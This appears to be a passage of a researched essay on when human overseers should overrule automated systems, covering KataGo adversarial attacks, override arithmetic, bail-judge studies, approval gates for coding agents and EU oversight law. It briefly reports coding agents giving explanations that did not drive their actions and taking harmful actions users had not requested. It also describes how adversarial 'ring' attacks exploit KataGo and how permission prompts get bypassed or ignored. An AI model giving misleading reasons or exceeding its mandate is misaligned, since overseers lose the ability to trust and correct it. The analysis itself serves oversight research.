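| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

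Different attackers produced these figures, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The 91% came from a new attack that tricks KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones, and the others all used some form of the ring. The two kinds of extra training worked well against the attacks they covered and made new ones harder. More search also helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attacker with the 65% win rate won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. But no defence withstood every new attacker, and one successful attacker needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. To a person, the new rings are only subtly different from the old one and about as easy to defend against. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cites such attacks as ways to exploit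 KataGo.

The attackers trained specifically to make KataGo blunder, so these win rates do not measure how often it blunders in ordinary games. But insurers face opponents too. A fraudster who discovers that the claims system always pays on a certain invoice layout will use that layout again, and an error rate of 1% on ordinary claims does not predict how much the insurer will lose to him. An examiner might still catch him if she sees enough of the files together to notice the same invoice number on forty claims.

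## When a weaker judge should overrule a stronger one

An amateur who knows about KataGo's weakness with rings of stones would be right to overrule it when it neglects one, but a commentator who disliked move 37 would have been wrong to overrule AlphaGo. Both people play far worse than the programs they are judging, so relative strength does not explain the difference. Whether a weaker judge should overrule depends on how often that kind of objection is correct, and on the consequences of overruling when it is right and when it is wrong.

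### The override condition

An automated system has an error rate *e*. Its overseer objects to a fraction *h* of its wrong decisions (her hit rate) and a fraction *f* of its right ones (her false-alarm rate), and she overrides every decision she objects to. Correcting a wrong decision brings a benefit *B*, and replacing a right one with a wrong one does harm *C*.

A fraction *eh* of all decisions are wrong ones that she corrects, which gains *ehB* per decision on average. A fraction (1 − *e*)*f* are right ones that she spoils, which loses (1 − *e*)*fC*. Overriding pays if the gain exceeds the loss. Rearranged, the condition is:

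*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)*C* / (*eB*)

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to object to a wrong decision than to a right one. The right side is a threshold that depends on how accurate the system is and what is at stake. The formula also assumes that replacing a wrong decision produces a right one, which is true when there are only two possible verdicts, such as pay and refuse. An overseer who spots a wrong drug dose may replace it with another wrong dose, which makes *B* smaller.

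If the benefit and the cost are equal, the condition is met only when more than half of the overrides are correct. The checker in the first section has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, so its ratio is 30, below the threshold of 99 for a system with a 1% error rate. If the office reversed all 258 decisions that this checker flagged, it would correct 60 mistakes and introduce 198 new ones, raising the daily total from 100 to 238.

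### The examiner against the claims system

Now suppose an examiner decides all 10,000 claims again without seeing the system's verdicts, and her errors are independent of the system's. She then errs on 5% of the claims the system gets right and 5% of those it gets wrong.

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner right | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 |
| Examiner wrong | 495 | 5 | 500 |
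| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The examiner and the system disagree on 590 claims, and the system is right on 495 of them. If the examiner's decision always stands, the office corrects 95 of the system's mistakes and introduces 495 new ones. Including the 5 claims that both get wrong, the office ends the day with 500 mistakes, compared with 100 if it had followed the system alone.

Her hit rate is 95% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so the ratio between them is 19, far below the threshold of 99. She is a careful checker, since few of any kind catch 95% of mistakes. The threshold is high because there are 9,900 right decisions she could wrongly flag and only 100 wrong ones to catch.

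Different assumptions about how her mistakes overlap with the system's would not justify letting her always prevail. The office's mistakes would then be her mistakes, and there would still be 500 of them. Even if she were right on every claim the system got wrong, her ratio would rise only to 19.8.

The answer can change when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the threshold falls to 9.9 and her ratio of 19 exceeds it. If a wrong override counts as one unit of harm, she prevents 950 units a day and causes 495. Her overrides reduce the total harm by 455 units a day, although the office makes five times as many mistakes.

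In an office that only pays or refuses, such a difference must come from the type of mistake. Suppose a wrongful refusal does ten times the harm of a wrongful payment because it leaves a family without money for repairs. When the examiner turns a refusal into a payment, she risks the smaller harm to correct the larger one, and her threshold is 9.9. When she turns a payment into a refusal, the harms are reversed and the threshold is 990. If the error rates are the same for both verdicts, the office should let her overrule refusals but not payments.

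None of this counts her time. Re-deciding every claim would still take about 209 examiners, and the gain would have to cover their wages.

### What happens when the system improves

Suppose the examiner stays as good as she is while the supplier improves the system.

| System's error rate | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, missed error ten times as costly | Disagreements a day | Examiner right |
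|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1.9 | 950 | 475 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 590 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 509 | 9 or 10 |

When both err 5% of the time, her ratio of 19 equals the threshold, and with equal costs it makes no difference who prevails. If their errors are independent and the costs are equal, the condition for overruling is that her error rate is lower than the machine's. A weaker judge who overrules whenever she disagrees then always does harm, which is Bainbridge's argument in numerical form.

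At an error rate of 0.1%, overriding the system does harm even if a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override. The examiner's disagreements would be worth acting on only if it were about 53 times as harmful. If an office sensibly gave her the final say when the system was new, the same arrangement could be making its decisions worse a few updates later. The office might not notice, because she would still be correcting a real mistake most days.

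She can meet the condition by overruling less often, because it applies to the set of overrides she makes and she does not have to act on every disagreement. Suppose she acts only on gross faults such as the £40,000 bicycle, and in a day corrects five of them and spoils one right decision. Her hit rate is only 5%, but her false-alarm rate is about 0.01%, so her ratio is 495. The office's mistakes fall from 100 to 96, a modest gain, even though she is five times as likely as the system to get an ordinary claim wrong.

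### The broken leg

In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the predictions of clinicians with those of statistical formulas. In all of the about 20 studies he could draw on, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians' informal judgement. But Meehl also described a case in which anybody should abandon the formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg.

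The formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to have affected it. Anyone who knows about the leg can predict better than the formula tonight, even if they know nothing else about the professor's habits. Economists call this private information, meaning information that the person has and the system lacks. It can let a weaker judge meet a very high threshold. Few wrong predictions involve a broken leg, so the hit rate is very low, but hardly any correct predictions of a cinema visit involve one, so the false-alarm rate is even lower.

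Suppose the system refuses a claim because the policy lapsed when the premiums stopped, but the examiner has just read a letter in which the bank admits it failed to send them. This is a "broken leg" case because the examiner knows a crucial fact that the system doesn't. She does not need to be good at judging claims to see that the system should reconsider this one.

Almost every case contains something unusual, and an unusual fact can be true, relevant and unknown to the system and still not be worth acting on. Suppose the system gets 1% of claims wrong, and some detail appears in 20% of those claims and in 10% of the ones it gets right. The detail raises the chance of a mistake only from 1% to about 2%, so an examiner who overruled the system every time she saw it would be wrong about 98% of the time. If wrongly overruling the system is as bad as wrongly deferring to it, overruling is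 justified only when the detail is more than 99 times as common among the wrong decisions as among the right ones. A striking detail probably feels much the same to her whether it is twice as common among the wrong decisions or 200 times as common.

She may also count something twice. If she adjusts for a claimant's recent move, the system may already have allowed for it through the new address. She rarely finds out when she is wrong, because if she refuses a claim the system would have paid and the claimant gives up, nobody learns that the system was right.

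### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures the results when American bail judges overrule an algorithm. It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law in this city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, so officially the judges and the algorithm had the same aim.

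The algorithm was a points system based on factors such as age and criminal record. It gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% overall.

The researchers could not directly check whether the overrides helped, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, and nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate roughly how defendants below a certain risk score would behave by looking at the cases of a judge who released nearly all of them. Where no judge was lenient enough, they extrapolated from the trend across judges. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would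 have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that they would not mistake a lenient judge for a poor predictor.

At the same release rates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. Overriding at random gives a ratio *h*/*f* of 1, so what these judges believed they had noticed did not, on average, help them choose which cases to override.

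The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, in similar cases, and used its inputs in much the same way. The two groups seem to differ in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which a defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, even though that case contained no information about the later defendants.

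Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. The main result also depends on the extrapolation. If the analysis had not used the random assignment of judges, the same data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But several other ways of extrapolating and narrower definitions of misconduct gave similar answers. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the work in 2025.

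The city cannot reliably limit overrides to the best six judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. Years of experience would not identify them either, since they had about as much as the other judges. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that difference is not enough to select judges by.

### Experiments on people working with AI

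Bail is only one task, and a points system from 2016 is a simple machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers released a successor about generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*).

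Both studies report results as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a correction for small samples. A *g* of −0.5 means the combination scored half a standard deviation worse than whatever the researchers compared it with.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
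| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

So AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger one alone. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. These people had much the same choice as an overseer who can override a machine, although many were taking advice on their own answer rather than supervising.

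The 2024 average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of +0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it, with a *g* of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
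| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People judging the hotel reviews did barely better than chance, and their interventions lowered the AI's accuracy by four percentage points. With the birds, people knew enough to use the AI's answers selectively. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits both the bail judges and the arithmetic. The bird result also shows that the combined performance of a person and an AI need not fall between their separate performances.

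These numbers compare each combination with the better of its two members, which is slightly harsh because in a small experiment the better one may owe part of its lead to luck. The experiments also mostly measured quantities such as accuracy, which counts all mistakes alike, so the examiner's overrides in the claims office, where a missed error costs ten times as much, would look like a failure. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that the 2024 study mostly covers simple classifiers that predate today's leading models. They also note that an estimated 97.7% of the variation in its results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. An average over such different experiments is a poor forecast for any particular office.

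The 2026 study answers part of that objection, because it finds the same pattern with almost none of the earlier study's experiments, though it covers only generative AI. Its estimate is −0.35, with a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18. That interval overlaps with the 2024 one, so the study does not show that combinations have got worse. The estimate also rests on much less evidence than the total of 420 papers suggests, because only 54 experiments had tested the AI alone. Without the eight outliers among them, the estimate shrinks to −0.20.

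AI agents did nearly all the work of the 2026 study, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on a different company's model, examined another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A sample of 30 could easily miss an error that affects one paper in 50.

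Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The 2024 study had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The later result is exploratory. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. But the result fits the override condition. If the examiner is better than the system at claims with handwritten receipts, the office can send her those claims from the start. She then doesn't need to decide, on each of the 10,000 claims, whether to trust her own judgment over the system's.

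### How much of the outcome belongs to the overseer

An overseer who follows this advice will seldom override anything, and may still take the blame when something goes wrong. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much she contributes. For a system that gives a verdict *Y* and a person who then determines the outcome *Z*, her responsibility is:

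Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the negative sum of each outcome's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the system's verdict is known, so the measure is the share of the uncertainty that the verdict does not resolve.

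If half of all claims deserve payment, both outcomes are equally likely before anyone sees the system's verdict, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The system's verdict matches that of the examiner who always prevails on 94.1% of claims, so the uncertainty remaining after seeing it is −(0.941 × log₂ 0.941 + 0.059 × log₂ 0.059), or about 0.32 bits, and her responsibility is 32%.

Her score may seem low because the measure counts only what she adds that an observer could not have predicted from the system's verdict. She decided every claim herself, but she gets little credit wherever she and the system agree. A higher score does not mean better oversight. She would score 100% if she ignored the files and tossed a coin for every claim, but only about 16% if she overruled only refusals, which was the sensible policy when wrongful refusals did ten times the harm. A regulator who set a minimum score could therefore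 reward bad overrides.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to an imaginary weapon system that classifies objects as targets, with an operator who can accept or reject each classification. Their ideal operator acts when the evidence exceeds a threshold of the same form as the override condition, with the odds multiplied by the ratio of costs. In their example, her responsibility falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

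That conclusion rests on generous assumptions about people. The model assumes the operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how good the machine is, which the bail judges evidently did not. It also assumes that her information is uncorrelated with the machine's and that everyone's abilities stay constant. Because the model leaves out time, it assigns the same responsibility to an operator who must approve each shot and to one who can only veto it. If Hawley's account is right, the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 makes that hard to accept.

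Douer and Meyer also assume at first that the operator and the machine's designers place the same value on each outcome. When they drop this assumption, the operator's responsibility can rise to 40% or 50%, even though the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator. An operator who cares far more than the designers did about sparing civilians has good reason to reject some of the machine's classifications, however accurate they are by the designers' priorities. So under this model the operator can still have authority over aims, as the examiner did when she objected to the 30-day rule.

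### The collision over Überlingen

Some overseers have only seconds to decide whom to believe. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at the same altitude on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates with its counterpart on the other aircraft so that one crew receives a command to climb and the other to descend.

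A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone while technicians worked on his equipment. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and they collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction. All 71 people on board died, many of them children.

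The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. He did not know that it was descending, because TCAS sent its commands only to the crews. TCAS had more recent measurements of the distance between the aircraft than his radar gave him, and it had coordinated the two manoeuvres. That coordination made overriding TCAS unusually risky, because by disregarding its command to climb, the Tupolev's crew also made the Boeing's correct response dangerous.

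German investigators found that the rules on what a crew should do in such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do the opposite, and controllers must not try to change the flight path of an aircraft whose crew has reported a TCAS command. Pilots may still disregard the command if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance when a stall warning sounds. Unlike the crew of the Tupolev, the people who wrote the rules had time to decide which exceptions should count.

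## Approval before each action

An approval gate makes an automated system wait for a person's approval before it acts. This gives overseers the time that Bainbridge thought they lacked, whereas the pilots over Überlingen had only seconds to decide which instruction to follow. Many AI products and some laws depend on such gates.

### What happens at a gate

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds that a folder of old backups takes up the most room and writes a command to delete it. Before running the command, the agent shows it to the programmer, perhaps with a line of explanation, and waits for them to allow or refuse it.

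The approval prompt leaves out context, such as whether another program still uses the folder, what the agent did in its previous twenty steps, and which other solutions it passed over. Mitchell and colleagues list what an overseer would need to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks and their settings, its plans, and its exchanges with other components, some of which change or vanish during the work. The user may not be able to find out even why the agent chose one tool over another. The explanation in the prompt may also be wrong, since agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions.

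The examiner's screen at the claims office might show the verdict, the amount and a one-line reason, but probably not that the same invoice number appears on forty other claims.

The approval step has no set deadline, but examiners must work quickly to keep up with the queue. Ten examiners who share the day's claims have about 29 seconds for each. If an examiner does not respond, the claim waits, so her absence delays decisions without letting wrong ones through. This default is safe only where waiting does little harm, and waiting may harm a family whose house has no roof.

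Approving an action usually takes one click, but a programmer who refuses has to tell the agent what to do instead or do the job himself. If an examiner who refuses a verdict must decide the claim herself, she spends ten minutes that were meant for about twenty other claims. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may choose not to override it if they think they cannot explain themselves well. The overseer has to do the extra work of refusing immediately, whereas the harm from a wrong approval usually falls on somebody else, later, and may never be traced to her.

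### Time without competence

Bainbridge's operator was slower than the computer and had worse judgment. Requiring approval before each action helps only with the first problem. Even with unlimited time, the examiner gets more claims wrong than the system does. She can stop a decision, but the approval requirement doesn't help her tell which ones to stop.

The pause is useful when she has more to go on than her own weaker opinion, such as the £40,000 bicycle or the letter from the bank. It is also useful before an action that nobody can undo. If a programmer reads the prompt and knows that the backup folder contains the only copy of last year's accounts, he can refuse the deletion without being a better programmer than the agent.

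### One dangerous command among many routine ones

People often don't read what they are asked to approve, according to an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude language models and Claude Code, a coding agent. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

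The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An automated check, a classifier that Anthropic now uses in place of most prompts, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also gives the number of times the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
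| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the automated check had reviewed the same commands, with either able to stop one, they would have caught 943, six more than the check alone. If the testers had caught the commands that the check missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have refused about 17 of those 116. Six is a small number, but the shortfall suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to notice.

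Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue or habit probably explains some of the drop, but the experiment cannot show how much.

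Ordinary users of Claude Code also refuse only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Plans arrive less often, and they describe the work in terms of what users wanted, which users know better than anyone. A plan is also easy to change before the work has started. The comparison shows that people who approve nearly every command still sometimes disagree with the agent. It does not prove that they judge plans well, because rejecting a plan may simply be the normal way to ask for changes, and most single commands are probably harmless.

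Many users also turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

The experiment's figure of 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often programmers catch real mistakes, which could be higher or lower. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and published it to justify a change that lets its agent work for longer without interruption. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and programmers might take more care with their own. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, so the experiment measured attention more than competence. Even more people would presumably approve a dangerous command that looked harmless.

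Anthropic also does not give the false-alarm rates from this experiment, so nobody can apply the override condition to the 89%.

Anthropic used a model to grade real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own modes and may have been doing different kinds of work in each. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

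### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that attention fades when little happens. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that, although anybody paying attention could see them.

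People also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a little like X-rays of luggage. They varied how many of the pictures contained one:

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Some of these misses may happen because people press the wrong button. Most of the effect disappeared when Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer. In later experiments with harder, more luggage-like pictures, corrections helped much less. An undo button at an approval gate could therefore help someone who clicks too quickly, but not someone who never saw the problem.

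Experts also miss more when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a screening clinic, where fewer than one case in a hundred is cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers. When radiologists read the same set on its own, where half the cases were cancer, they missed 12%. They had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed in the clinic.

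Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people searching for something rare mostly become less willing to report it, rather than less able to see it. This is partly sensible because, under the override condition, an overseer should need stronger evidence to object when errors are rarer. But a radiologist who misses a cancer does far more harm than one who orders an unnecessary second X-ray, and a reviewer who stops looking early never weighs the evidence.

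An examiner in the claims office would find it hard to stay alert. She handles 1,000 claims a day at 29 seconds each and sees about ten wrong verdicts, most of them plausible. If 5 of the office's 100 daily mistakes are gross faults, as in the earlier example, she sees one every two days, among 2,000 claims.

### Why better systems make attention more expensive

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive for an employer as the system improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result from a simple model.

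In the model, a reviewer can check each decision carefully or just approve it. The employer cannot see which she does, only whether the final decision is right, and pays her a bonus *R* when it is. The system has an error rate *e*. Careful checking takes effort *k* and corrects a fraction *h* of the system's errors, while just approving corrects none.

Careful checking changes the outcome only if the system was wrong and she catches it, which happens with probability *eh*. So it raises her expected pay by *ehR*. She will make the effort only if that is at least *k*, which means:

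*R* ≥ *k* / (*eh*)

If the error rate halves, the bonus for each correct claim has to double to make checking worth the examiner's effort. Suppose she values the effort of a careful check at £5, and the check catches 95% of mistakes. At a 1% error rate, the bonus must be at least £5 / (0.01 × 0.95), or about £526. Nearly all claims are correct whether she checks them or not, so the office would pay about £526 a claim for £5 of effort.

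Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy, however elaborate, the amount needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than under a simple bonus.

The result assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. If the office could fine an examiner £526 for every mistake she let through, it could get the same effort for ordinary wages. Few people would accept such a job, but the threat of dismissal or losing a professional licence might work a little like a fine.

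In the model, careful checking also never turns a right decision into a wrong one. But the claims examiner would overturn 495 right decisions a day if her view always prevailed, so a bonus for accuracy would encourage her to approve everything. The bonus would then reward her for not overseeing the system, and on these figures that would give the better result.

*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of research by its faculty members Bastani and Cachon, describes how a firm might respond. It can limit or delay its use of AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It can also look for a system with predictable weaknesses, so that reviewers know where to concentrate. For example, if an office knows its system struggles with handwritten receipts, reviewers can focus on the claims that include them instead of checking all 10,000.

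Some evidence suggests that people do ration their attention in this way. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. For a small share of decisions to which the employer already knows the answer, it deliberately shows the reviewer a wrong verdict and pays her a bonus if she corrects it. If 5% of claims contain a planted error, a bonus of about £105 for each one caught is enough to make £5 of effort worthwhile:

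| System's error rate | Bonus for each correct claim | Average cost per claim with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £105 | £5 |
| 1% | £526 | £5 |
| 0.1% | £5,263 | £5 |

The cost in the last column stays the same because the examiner's reward depends on how many errors the office plants, not on how many the system makes. Planting errors also makes them less rare, which should help with the problem that Wolfe and colleagues found. Airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to luggage X-rays.

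The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot them. The office can easily invent an error such as a £40,000 bicycle, or reuse old mistakes that somebody has corrected, but it cannot plant a kind of mistake that nobody has recognised yet. Planted errors can therefore keep the examiner alert and show how attentive she is, but a good score on them doesn't guarantee that she can judge the system's hardest cases.

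### The doctors who signed for Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna is a large American health insurer. Its PxDx software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was on a list of those for which Cigna considered the procedure acceptable. If it was not, the software put the claim in a batch for refusal, and one of the company's doctors signed the batch.

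The reporters found that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting technology that did not use AI, applied only to certain routine, low-cost tests, and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. However, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay may still receive a bill.

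Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their insurance plans had promised that a medical director would make the decision and that Cigna had left it to software. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to continue. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling did not settle what the doctors had done.

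If PxDx only matched codes, a doctor could add little by matching them again, so Cigna's defence has some merit. But in that case, the important medical judgement was choosing which diagnoses to put on the list. A doctor who signed a batch of refusals without opening the files could not know whether that choice suited a particular patient.

### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may therefore be tempted to avoid this restriction by adding a person who approves every decision. European guidance is intended to prevent this by requiring the person's involvement to be meaningful.

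Article 14 of the AI Act goes further for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
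- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

These rules do not generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is some remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

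Sterz and colleagues criticise the uneven detail of Article 14, which specifies a stop button but leaves open how much an overseer has to understand. The article also singles out automation bias from many other psychological problems, such as exhaustion. Awareness of that bias may not help much, since people remain prone to it even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 14 would probably not apply to the invented claims office at all, because the Act's list mentions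 insurance only for assessing risks and setting prices for life and health cover.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised that people must keep their discretion, and seven required meaningful human involvement. Green found that none of the seven precisely defined "meaningful", but together they suggested that overseers should be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

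Green argues that the evidence supports none of these hopes. People allowed to override algorithms tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more, and seeing an algorithm's score can change, without their noticing, which facts they consider important. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. He acknowledges a more encouraging study, in which child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

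Some guidance treats an overseer's near-constant agreement with the system as a sign that the decisions are really automated. That makes sense if the overseer isn't reading the decisions, but requiring regular disagreement would do harm where the system is accurate. If the claims office had to override 5% of its decisions, it would override 500 a day. Only 100 of the day's decisions are wrong, so at least 400 of the overrides would replace a right decision with a wrong one.

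Green's second complaint is that oversight makes bad systems easier to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score that cannot change any sentence cannot improve one. He argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy or fairness, it should have kept the score out of sentencing.

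His alternative puts the main check before the system goes into use. A government agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, would be forbidden. If the agency wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would have to test whether they could, first with laypeople in experiments and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's report and could reject the proposal. Cambridge, Massachusetts, similarly requires its departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

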